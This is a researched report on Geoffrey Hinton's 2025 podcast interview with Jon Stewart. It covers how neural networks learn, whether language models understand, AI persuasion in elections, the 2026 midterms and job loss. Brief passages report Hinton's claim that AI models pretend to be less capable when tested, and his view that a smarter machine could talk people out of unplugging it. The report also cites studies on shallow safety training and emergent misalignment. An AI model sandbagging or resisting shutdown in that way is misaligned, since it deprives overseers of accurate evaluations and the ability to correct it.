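# Geoffrey Hinton on The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart (October 2025)

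## The episode, its speakers and its reception

*AI: What Could Go Wrong? with Geoffrey Hinton* is an episode of *The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart*, a podcast from the American channel Comedy Central, released on 9 October 2025. The comedian Jon Stewart interviews Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, about how artificial intelligence works and what people should fear from it. About half of the conversation is a lesson on neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units whose behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them. The rest is mostly about the dangers of AI. Hinton distinguishes misuse, which is harm done by people using AI, from loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop or correct them.

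In his introduction, recorded the day before the release, Stewart told listeners that the frightening part would come second, because he had needed the explanation first. The audio version lasts 1 hour 42 minutes and 51 seconds. The video is apparently a little shorter, at 98 minutes according to Ludditus' undated blog post *One more interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. Advertising may explain the difference, since the podcast feed names two sponsors and the video's captions include an advertisement for only one.

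Two unofficial transcripts cover the whole episode. Ludditus took one from the video's own captions, and Singju Post (2025), a transcript website, published the other. They agree on nearly everything of substance, but both have errors. The Singju Post version attributes the producers' closing chat to Hinton, including a question about how Donald Trump's administration keeps its rage so fresh. It also introduces him as an adviser to the Vector Institute, where the captions have the Schwartz Reisman Institute. In a passage on what experiences are, the captions mistakenly repeat a clause about "things that aren't really there". In the Singju Post version, Hinton contrasts things that are there with things that are not, which makes better sense.

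### Hinton and Stewart

Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist, and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He told Stewart that he started working on neural networks in 1972 and wanted to find out how the brain learns. According to Media Tech Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), he moved to Google in 2013, won a Turing Award (the best-known prize in computing), and taught Ilya Sutskever, who became one of the most influential scientists at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The Good Fight's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that he shared the Nobel Prize with John Hopfield. Hinton called the award "slightly embarrassing since I don't do physics" and said he did not at first believe the phone call.

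Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* (2023). PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* gives much the same reason, his worry about where unchecked AI could lead. He does not seem to have quarrelled with the company, since he told Stewart that he got along extremely well with his colleagues there and that Google had behaved responsibly when it kept its early chatbots from the public.

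Stewart's interview was one of many in the campaign that followed. Media Tech Democracy released a conversation with Hinton two days before Stewart's, and The Good Fight released one three weeks after it. Hinton has also taken his case to politicians. He said on the podcast that he had recently talked with the US senator Bernie Sanders, who was "getting the idea". A photograph in KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) shows Hinton addressing a briefing on AI that Sanders led for senators at the Capitol on 16 September 2026.

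Stewart is best known as the host of *The Daily Show*, Comedy Central's satirical news programme. He left it and returned in early 2024 to host one night a week (Kennedy, 2024, *Jon Stewart returns to 'The Daily Show' ahead of 2024 election*). In between, he made *The Problem with Jon Stewart* for Apple's streaming service, and AI played some part in how that ended. In October 2023 Stewart told his staff that he and Apple had agreed to part. According to several staff members cited in CNN's report (Goldman, *Jon Stewart's show on Apple is over because of disagreements about China*), Apple had concerns about the subjects of three planned shows, which included China, Israel and artificial intelligence. Morris (2023), in *Apple reportedly cancels Jon Stewart's Apple TV+ show*, cited a *New York Times* report that also named China and AI.

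Stewart gave his own version in April 2024, on an episode of *The Daily Show* with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. He said that Apple had asked him not to interview her and had refused to let him discuss AI. He asked, "Why are they so afraid to even have these conversations?" Apple did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment, so this account comes largely from Stewart. AI was also one of several disputed subjects, so saying that Apple dropped him over it would be too strong.

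Stewart already had firm views on what AI would do to jobs when he met Hinton. In June 2024 he said on another podcast that the technology would "decimate labor", and guessed that versions not yet public could replace 70% of the workforce (Berger, 2024, *Jon Stewart rings the alarm on AI*). He knew much less about how it worked, and told Hinton that to him AI was "just a slightly more flattering search engine".

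### The order of the conversation

Hinton starts from that search engine and explains how matching keywords differs from understanding a question. He moves on to brain cells, and then to an imaginary network that must decide whether a picture contains a bird. This leads him to backpropagation, the calculation that finds, for every connection at once, whether raising or lowering its strength would reduce the network's error. He then turns to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text and can then write and converse. The warnings begin before he has finished explaining. While the bird network is still guessing at random, Stewart jokes that this is the thing that will kill everyone in ten years, and Hinton half agrees, saying that an advance on it might.

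Stewart asks when Hinton stepped back and began to worry. Hinton says he did so too late, in early 2023. They talk a little longer about training, particularly how people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. Stewart brings up Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and asks how much its operators control it. They then discuss misuse, with rigged elections and new nerve agents as the main examples.

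The conversation is loosest in the middle of the second half, where it covers the motives of technology executives, the replacement of office work, and the prospects for regulation. Hinton describes meeting a member of China's Politburo who, he thought, understood the risk of loss of control better than American politicians do. He also attacks cuts to American science funding, a complaint he repeated in an interview with Callaway (2026, *Geoffrey Hinton*). Almost in passing, he says that AI models already pretend to be less able than they are when people test them.

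The conversation then turns to sentience, because Stewart assumes that a machine would have to be sentient before it turned on people. Hinton responds with the examples of a hallucination of pink elephants and a robot whose camera someone has tampered with. Stewart asks why anyone should fear a machine that people can unplug, and Hinton says that a much cleverer machine would talk them out of it. The last questions are about electricity and a financial bubble, which Hinton considers real threats, but not ones that will destroy humanity.

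After Hinton leaves, Stewart discusses the interview with his producers, Brittany Mehmedovic and Gillian Spear. Spear says she will have to listen again at half speed. She wonders what sort of moment would make governments coordinate, and Stewart guesses it will come after Skynet, the machine enemy in the *Terminator* films. The episode ends with listeners' questions about Trump that are unrelated to AI.

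### How Stewart's questions work

Hinton teaches much of the lesson by correcting Stewart's guesses. Stewart supposes that learning makes new connections between brain cells, and Hinton replies that it mainly changes the strength of existing ones. When Stewart asks whether the areas that light up in brain scans are the cells for a particular object, Hinton answers, "Not exactly". When Stewart skips to how a network learns to see, Hinton tells him he is jumping ahead and returns to one small edge in one picture. Stewart also suggests that certain cells respond to broad ideas such as "animal" and others to narrower ones, which Hinton calls a sensible theory, though nobody really knows. Hinton likens Stewart to a bright pupil at the front of the class who knows nothing yet but "asks these good questions".

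Hinton corrects himself once in response to Stewart's amazement. He says that the computing power available in 1986 was too small by a factor of about a billion. When Stewart repeats the number, Hinton says "I don't want to exaggerate here" and lowers it to perhaps a million.

Both men draw comparisons from politics. When Hinton describes brain cells that set each other off, Stewart thinks of the film *Minions*. Hinton says that the cells are more like political coalitions, and Stewart extends the comparison to a "big tent" and then to a brain that works by peer pressure. Hinton remarks that North Korea would love brains to follow rules, and he likens a chatbot's eagerness to please to that of the US attorney general. Stewart pictures a sentient machine with an ego as Donald Trump. Near the end, Hinton jokes that "we" are lucky to have a president who would manage an AI crash sensibly, and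 Stewart plays along by assuming that he means Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada.

In the second half, Stewart supplies more of the premises himself, and Hinton tends to go along with them. Stewart's theory is that the heads of the big technology companies each want to rule the world, and Hinton finds "quite a lot of truth in what you say". Stewart thinks that about 3% of OpenAI's users pay for its product, and neither man asks where the figure comes from. Stewart does push back in places. He asks twice why rival countries would cooperate on safety, and his question about unplugging is fair. But he has no way to test a claim about how AI models behave. When Hinton tells him that they play dumb when tested, he can only say "Come on", and Hinton assures him that they do.

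### Reception and later interviews

Press coverage of the episode is hard to find, and no audience figures seem to be public. The written response comes mostly from personal bloggers, who liked the lesson on neural networks best. The day after the release, Ott (2025) wrote in *What Could Go Wrong?* that he doubted he had ever heard a clearer explanation of the subject. He also admired Stewart's questions about society and politics, and he repeated as fact the remark about models that pretend to be dumber than they are.

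A software developer made a similar judgement two days later. barefootcoder's *Deeper Into the AI Wave* (2025) describes Stewart as impatient to get to the dangers while Hinton builds up Stewart's knowledge "brick by brick". The blogger found this "utterly brilliant" and thought it left Stewart with a firmer grasp of both the benefits and the risks. The post goes further than Hinton did by crediting him with the view that brains are already known to work as language models do. Hinton said that people choose their next word in pretty much the same way, but he also told Stewart that the models are "not exactly like us".

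On 15 October the American writer Andrew Tobias devoted a blog post, *Artificial Intelligence*, to other people's recommendations (Tobias, 2025). One reader, Kris M, recommended the episode, saying that the lesson in roughly the first 50 minutes might be too basic for some people but was "absolutely essential for me". Kris M wished every member of Congress would listen to the episode and then pass a quiz set by Hinton.

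The blogger Ludditus hated the episode, complaining of "98 minutes of chit-chatting", and downloaded the captions to read and search them at a more bearable speed. The resulting transcript is the better of the two. In the post, Ludditus objects to long recorded conversations in general and does not dispute anything Hinton said.

Four blog posts are weak evidence of how the audience received the episode, especially since people who write about a podcast have usually enjoyed it. None of the four writers checked Hinton's claims, so their posts don't help establish whether he was right.

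Stewart has continued to interview people about AI. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor discussed the future of work on the podcast, in an episode that MIT (2026) announced on 22 April 2026. On 29 July, the writer Cory Doctorow gave a more sceptical view of the industry in *AI and the Enshittification Era with Cory Doctorow* (The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart, 2026). On 5 October, Stewart interviewed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic the month before, on *The Daily Show*. Previty (2026) reported in *Jon Stewart Stunned by Whistleblower Who Warned AI Could Threaten Humanity* that Coxon's warnings left Stewart "dumbstruck".

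## How Hinton explained learning in neural networks

### Pings, votes and coalitions

Hinton began with the brain, because the basic design of artificial networks comes from it. A brain cell, or neuron, can do little more than "go ping". It receives pings from other neurons, and each one counts as a number of votes for or against pinging itself. The number of votes is the strength of the connection, usually called its weight. An artificial network does the same thing with arithmetic. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, which is negative for a vote against, then adds up the results and turns the total into an output.

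Hinton described a concept as a coalition of neurons that ping together. The coalition for a spoon shares most of its members with the one for a fork, and the coalitions for cat and dog share the neurons for being animate, hairy and possibly a pet. The more similar two things are, the more their coalitions overlap. In a 2023 interview, On the Media's *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton contrasted this with ordinary symbols, which can only be the same or different. He also suggested that memories are spread over many cells, because brain cells keep dying and people don't lose a memory with each one.

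Ordinary software follows steps that a programmer worked out in advance. People write programs for neural networks too, but Hinton said that these only set out how the connection strengths should change. His first example was a rule, proposed by the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949, that strengthens the connection between neurons A and B if B pings shortly after A. *The Cell Assembly* (Milner, 1957) quotes Hebb's own wording, which is a little stricter because it requires A to help fire B repeatedly or persistently.

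Hinton said computer simulations soon showed that the rule does not work by itself, because every connection becomes very strong, all the neurons ping at once, and "you have a seizure". In its simplest mathematical form, the rule changes a weight by a small constant times A's activity times B's activity. None of those numbers is negative, so connections can only grow. Stronger connections cause more pinging, which strengthens them further.

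Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956), in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, simulated Hebb's and Milner's theories on an IBM 704 computer. They reported a mixed result rather than a seizure. Groups of cells that fire together did form in an unorganised network, but they did "not yet act just as the theory requires".

The runaway appears more clearly in Milner's paper, which is an argument rather than a simulation. Milner compared Hebb's network to a nuclear reactor, where activity stays level only if each event sets off one more on average. A reactor corrects small surges, but in Hebb's network they grow because cells that receive many signals at once fire more easily. The network can therefore settle only at "full on" or "full off". Milner proposed adding cells that inhibit their neighbours, while Hinton's remedy was to let connections weaken as well as strengthen.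 Modern networks do both, since their weights can be negative and can fall as well as rise.

### A bird detector built by hand

The input to Hinton's bird network is a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, or a million numbers that each give one pixel's brightness. No single number is much use for recognising a bird, which might be an ostrich close up or a seagull in the distance. Edges help, since people can recognise birds in line drawings.

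Hinton's edge detector is a unit connected to two neighbouring columns of three pixels each. Suppose a bright pixel counts as 1 and a dark one as 0. The three pixels on the left have a weight of +1, the three on the right have a weight of -1, and the unit pings if its total reaches 2. If the left column is bright and the right one dark, the total is 3 and the unit pings. If both columns are equally bright, the total is 0 and it doesn't ping. A fainter edge, with the right column half as bright as the left, gives 1.5, so this unit misses it. This is one reason a vision system needs huge numbers of detectors, for every position, angle and scale.

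The next layer detects combinations of edges. Two rows of edges that meet at a point might be a beak, and a rough circle of edges might be an eye. Hinton told The Good Fight that neither is good evidence alone, because the corner of a table can look like a beak. But a higher unit can ping when a possible beak and a possible eye are in the right positions for a bird's head, and a unit above that can combine heads with feet and wing tips. Wiring all this by hand "would take, like, forever".

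### Learning the weights

The lazy alternative is to start with small random weights. The network then gives every picture a 50% chance of being a bird. You could raise one weight slightly and keep the change if a picture of a bird now gets 50.01%. But a change that helps with one picture may hurt with others, so each experiment needs a whole batch of pictures. Hinton supposed that the network had a trillion connections. At one experiment a second, testing each weight once would take about 32,000 years, and each weight needs to change many times.

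Backpropagation avoids this by using the chain rule from calculus. If a weight affects a unit's output, and that output affects the error, you multiply the two rates of change to find out how the weight affects the error. The network first calculates forwards, from the pixels to an answer, and a formula called the loss (L) measures how wrong the answer is. The calculation then runs backwards through the layers, multiplying rates of change as it goes. This gives a gradient, ∂L/∂w, for each weight w, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Every weight then moves a small step in the opposite direction:

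new w = w - η·∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. A chain with two weights is enough to show the whole procedure. The input is 1 and the first weight is 0.5, so the middle unit's output is 0.5. The second weight is 0.4, so the final total is 0.2. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(-total)), turns this total into a probability (p) of 54.98% that the picture shows a bird. The picture does show a bird, so the loss is -ln p, or about 0.598. A probability of 100% would give a loss of zero.

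The backward pass starts with the gradient for the total, which is p - 1 for this loss and output function, or about -0.450. The second weight multiplies a signal of 0.5, so its gradient is -0.450 × 0.5, or about -0.225. The first weight affects the total only through the second, so its gradient is -0.450 × 0.4, or about -0.180. Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight becomes about 0.518 and the second about 0.423, and the probability of "bird" rises to 55.45%.

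Hinton told Stewart that backpropagation is a trillion times faster than changing one weight at a time, which is about right. The backward calculation takes roughly as much computation as the forward one, according to *Who invented backpropagation?*, an online history of the method. One forward and one backward pass therefore replace a trillion experiments with individual weights.

But the edge detector above could not learn this way. Its output is all or nothing, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on it, and the gradient is zero. Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* describes how the engineer Bernard Widrow tried in the 1960s to train two layers of such units and never found a method. Widrow later said that backpropagation needs "a smooth nonlinearity", which the sigmoid provides.

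### Who invented backpropagation, and what it lacked

Hinton told Stewart that "many different people invented this computation", and the record supports him. Frank Rosenblatt used a similar name in 1962 for a much cruder procedure. Seppo Linnainmaa described the modern calculation in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors, not neural networks. According to Liu, Paul Werbos developed it in 1971 but could not get it published until about 1982, the year David Rumelhart reinvented it.

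Press reports have often credited Hinton with inventing backpropagation, which he called "completely wrong" in a statement quoted in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020). He said he had only shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and that this made it popular.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams demonstrated this kind of learning in a short 1986 paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They gave a small network two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and had to name the relative. They trained it on 100 of the 104 possible facts, and it got the other four right. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated nationality or age. Yet the network learned features that nobody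 had programmed. After training, one unit between the input and output distinguished English people from Italians, another tracked their generation, and a third tracked their branch of the family.

Hinton and Stewart shouted "Eureka" at this point in the lesson, but Hinton himself was slower to accept backpropagation. Liu recounts that when Rumelhart told him about it in 1982, Hinton explained why he thought it wouldn't work. One of his arguments was that training would get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes things worse even though much better settings exist elsewhere. He returned to backpropagation after more than a year of trying to improve a rival method. On The Good Fight, he attributed the local-minimum objection to supporters of rule-based AI. Rumelhart and colleagues found that their networks rarely got badly stuck in practice, and that a few extra connections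 usually provided a way round.

Hinton also told Stewart that he and his colleagues were "very disappointed when it didn't work", which slightly overstates the failure. He said on The Good Fight that early networks could read postcodes, and at one point they read the amounts on about 10% of North American cheques. But they couldn't recognise real objects in photographs because they lacked enough data and computing power. The web later supplied the pictures, but someone had to label them. Hinton credited the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li with building the large labelled collection that computer vision needed.

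In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network in Li's image recognition contest and did much better than the existing technology, On the Media reported. The network also supports the most surprising part of Hinton's lesson, that edge detectors appear without anyone designing them. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) shows pictures of what the network's first layer learned, and many of them are edges and stripes at various angles. The designers did help the network in a way Hinton left out of the lesson, by building it to copy each detector automatically across the whole picture so that it didn't have to learn the same edge separately in every place.

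Higher layers are messier. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a car detector that combines windows above with wheels below, much like Hinton's example of a beak and an eye. But it also describes a unit that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so not every unit represents a single concept.

Hinton corrected his estimate of the missing computing power from a factor of a billion to a factor of a million, which is reasonable for vision. A typical laboratory computer in 1986 managed at most about a million calculations a second, and the two graphics chips behind the 2012 network managed about three trillion. But even a billion was too low for the language models behind chatbots. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took several hundred thousand times as much calculation to train as the 2012 network did.

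Researchers have not settled whether the brain learns this way. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that their procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains", at least in its current form. Hinton still thinks the brain must somehow work out whether to strengthen or weaken each connection, but he said on The Good Fight that nobody knows how. He also gave a reason to suspect that the brain uses a different method. The largest language models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples. A person has about 100 trillion connections but lives for about two billion seconds, so the brain has plenty of connections and little experience. Hinton expressed much less of this doubt to Stewart, and a listener could easily have concluded that people learn by backpropagation.

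### From birds to words

A language model learns by the same procedure, but it predicts the next word instead of recognizing a bird. It first turns each word, or fragment of a word, into a pattern of active features. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" produce very similar patterns because they mean similar things. Hinton summarized the next stage by saying that these features "all interact with each other". In current models, much of this interaction happens through attention, a mechanism that calculates how much each word's features should draw on those of the words before it. After many layers, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word.

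Suppose the text begins "fish and", and the model gives "chips" a probability of 20%. If the next word is "chips", the loss is -ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Backpropagation then changes all the weights slightly so that "chips" would get a little more than 20% next time. The great advantage over vision is that nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answer. To write, the model picks a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

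Hinton said that most of the learning happens at this stage. The next stage is human feedback training, in which people's ratings shape the model's answers. Hinton called this "human reinforcement learning" and compared it to training a dog. People cannot rate every answer, so developers usually train a second network to predict their ratings, then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The effects can be large. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times bigger.

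Stewart asked who controls Grok, joking that Elon Musk had found it too woke and turned it into "mega-Hitler" (according to the captions in Ludditus) or "MAGA Hitler" (according to Singju Post). He probably meant "MechaHitler", which Grok called itself in July 2025. Hinton replied that the operators control what they reinforce, but that this shaping is "fairly superficial" and someone else can easily reshape the same model later.

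Grok was a poor example of this, although Hinton didn't object to it. Musk's company xAI blamed faulty instructions that the chatbot received along with users' posts, and said the underlying model was not the cause. Operators can change a chatbot's behaviour in an afternoon by rewriting such instructions, without any training.

Recent research mostly supports Hinton's view that the shaping is shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a model's answer, which helps explain why later training can undo it. But a little training can also have wide effects. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found that models trained to write insecure code then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

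Another of Hinton's remarks may explain both results. He told Stewart that a model must be able to adopt "any possible personality", because it has to predict text by every kind of author. If so, later training mostly selects among characters the model can already produce, and a small change might be enough to select a different one. The word "superficial" is less accurate for the newer practice of rewarding models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers now use this practice heavily, and it improves models' reasoning as well as their behavior.

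### Whether language models understand

When Hinton described next-word prediction, Stewart said that the model "doesn't understand it" and that this was "merely a statistical exercise". Hinton replied that many people say so, including the linguist Noam Chomsky, and asked how Stewart decides what word to say next. Stewart had no idea. Hinton said that Stewart does it much as a language model does, with the words so far activating features that interact to produce a word that fits.

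Stewart's best objection was about white lies. He may know what he wants to say but hold back because it would be rude, which seems to involve feelings and morals as well as prediction. Hinton answered that this too is neurons pinging, and that networks can also think slowly and deliberately. That is probably true, but everything a brain does is neurons pinging, so the fact that networks ping too can't show that they choose words the same way brains do.

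Hinton made a better argument on The Good Fight. You can predict words moderately well with a big table of common phrases, in which "chips" often follows "fish and". To predict them really well, he said, you have to understand the text, particularly when the next word begins the answer to a question. His favourite illustration, from On the Media, was ChatGPT's description of a lost sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence. ChatGPT wrote that socks were endowed with inalienable rights by their manufacturer, where the original has the Creator. A table of phrases would not produce that substitution. Still, Hinton goes too far when he says that understanding is the only way to predict well, since a network might find another method nobody has thought of.

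Hinton presents Chomsky as thinking that statistics are silly and language is innate, but Chomsky's published objection is more specific. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argued that such programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones, so we can learn nothing about human language from them. Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training small models on English and on versions of it with unnatural word orders and grammatical rules. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently, which counts against Chomsky on this point, although it doesn't show that they understood it.

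Researchers can now look for understanding inside the models, which gives better evidence than the models' answers alone. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the features active in one of Anthropic's Claude models. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When it wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhymes were active before it began the line, and changing them changed the line. That is hard to describe as looking up common phrases. But the same study found that the model added numbers using an unusual pair of parallel methods and, when asked how, wrongly said it had carried the one, as children do at school.

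The best evidence on Stewart's side comes from models that predict well without learning the principle behind what they predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the paths of planets. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law that best fitted them changed from one set of solar systems to another. The network was small and specialised, so the result is weak evidence about how much the largest language models understand. But it shows that Hinton cannot infer understanding from good predictions alone, and that researchers have to check for it case by case.

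## Misuse, job loss and regulation

Stewart told Hinton that the people who own AI frightened him more than AI itself. His example was the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated for a long time when an interviewer suggested that he would prefer the human race to endure. In reply, Hinton distinguished misuse from loss of control. He called the risks of misuse "the more urgent ones" and began with elections.

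### Elections and personal data

Hinton's example was the American midterm elections, then thirteen months away. He said anyone who wanted to corrupt them with AI would need detailed data on American citizens, because with enough information about somebody "you know what will trigger them". He joked that Stewart might think of someone who had been collecting such data. He probably meant Elon Musk, whose Department of Government Efficiency had sought access to federal databases earlier that year. Stewart compared this kind of manipulation to ultra-processed food, which manufacturers design to get past the brain's defences, and Hinton liked the analogy.

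Two large studies from December 2025 suggest that AI can change political opinions, but that personal data helps it very little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, paid almost 77,000 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Researchers contacted some participants again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

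The researchers tailored replies to each participant in three ways. They put the participant's initial rating and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included nine further details such as age and party, and used a second model with the same information to pick the most persuasive reply. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point.

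Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found a similar result in an experiment before Poland's 2025 presidential election. They randomly assigned 2,118 Poles to chatbots that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Afterwards, the two groups' preferences between the candidates differed by about 10 points, and each chatbot accounted for about half of that gap. Without tailoring, the gap was 1.6 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the chatbots had to avoid facts and evidence, the gap was 7.7 points smaller.

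One of their results does support Hinton. Trzaskowski's supporters rated themselves 4.4 points more likely to vote after talking to his chatbot than after talking to Nawrocki's, and this effect disappeared without tailoring. But Nawrocki's chatbot had no such effect on his own supporters, even with tailoring, so the result may be due to chance.

Other researchers still consider the question unsettled. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that findings on tailoring conflict, and that an after-the-fact analysis by Lin and colleagues ranked tailoring as the most effective strategy. The randomized comparison deserves more weight, because a chatbot might tailor its arguments most when talking to people already receptive to them.

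Neither study tested exactly what Hinton described, because the models had a few facts about each person rather than years of browsing and shopping records. The experiments also did not examine whether data might help a campaign choose which voters to approach. A chatbot that starts with no personal data can still respond to what the person types. Hinton may be right that it helps to know your audience, but a manipulator may not need to collect data on everyone first.

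The effects were smaller in the United States, where Lin and colleagues ran their experiment with 2,306 people two months before the 2024 election. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. These are points on a preference scale, not percentages of voters who changed sides. The share who said they would vote for Harris rose by about 2 percentage points after a conversation with her chatbot. Even that is a lot by the standards of political advertising, which realistically shifts less than one percentage point of votes, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

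Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every persuasive feature they tested would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed with it. About 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation. The errors probably didn't make the chatbots more persuasive, since explicitly telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. Persuasive models made far more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The researchers also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o by using a second model to choose its replies, so a manipulator would not need a leading laboratory's best system.

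However, David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Waldron that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which he considered a high bar. The British participants were paid volunteers, and few voters are likely to spend nine minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot without pay.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns did use AI heavily in the 2026 midterms, mostly to make advertisements. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, up from about $60,000 in the 2024 elections, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By late October, researchers and reporters had identified more than 200 such ads, and no federal rules covered them, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026).

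Many of the ads put opponents in scenes that never happened. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* on ads that placed candidates beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) lists defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

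The ads apparently failed to sway voters, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republicans suffered heavy losses, and James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. But the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Fake scenes in an attack ad also differ from a personal message that exploits one voter's weaknesses, and reporters would find a secret campaign of such messages much harder to spot. The midterms therefore don't refute Hinton's warning, but there is no good evidence that what he described happened.

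### Brexit and Cambridge Analytica

Hinton gave Brexit as a historical example. He said that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, took detailed information on voters from Facebook and used it for targeted advertising. He added that nobody had properly investigated whether this decided the referendum, because the people who benefited had won.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), did investigate Cambridge Analytica, starting in 2017. It examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) concluded that the company was not involved in the referendum campaign, apart from some early enquiries about UKIP data. UKIP was a party that campaigned to leave the EU. The company had combined Facebook data with commercial records, but these mainly concerned American voters. Some of its staff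 worried about their bosses' public claims of influence.

Hinton therefore seems to have named the wrong company, although campaigners did use targeted advertising in the referendum. Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, gave personal data to AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm with links to Cambridge Analytica. AggregateIQ used Facebook's ordinary tools to find people who resembled those in the data and showed them ads. The ICO understood that the firm had also sorted voters by how persuadable they seemed.

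Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that Brexit supporters had misrepresented the letter as clearing the Leave campaigns of all wrongdoing, when its scope was limited. The complaint is fair, and the limited scope also supports Hinton. The regulator was enforcing data law and did not try to measure how many votes the ads changed, so he was right that its investigation left this open.

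### Nerve agents and viruses

Stewart suggested new nerve agents as another risk and hoped Hinton would play it down, but Hinton said the risk was real. Hinton later mentioned a virus that is "very lethal, very contagious, and very slow" as a much worse danger than a financial crash. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several AI companies added safeguards in 2025 for this reason. Failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists, and making a weapon takes materials and practical skill as well as instructions.

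### Jobs, electricity and the bubble

Hinton said much less about jobs. Stewart observed that the Industrial Revolution and globalisation had disrupted work over decades, and asked whether AI would do so much faster. Hinton thought this "very probable". He said that most people expect AI to replace "mundane intellectual labor", although some economists disagree.

Companies have not yet blamed AI for many layoffs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs in the United States between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off more than 1.5 million people a month in total. The count relies on companies' own explanations, and they may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway or not mention its role. Goldman also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres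 was 319,000 jobs above its trend, but those jobs are little help to people in other fields, such as graphic designers, who have lost work.

Layoffs may be the wrong measure of job loss, because a company can also shrink by not hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. They attributed the gap to companies not hiring. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

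This looks more like what Hinton predicted, but the researchers named AI only as a possible cause. The decline began within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023, too soon for AI to have replaced many office workers. Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates were rising. AI might explain more of the gap in later months than at the start.

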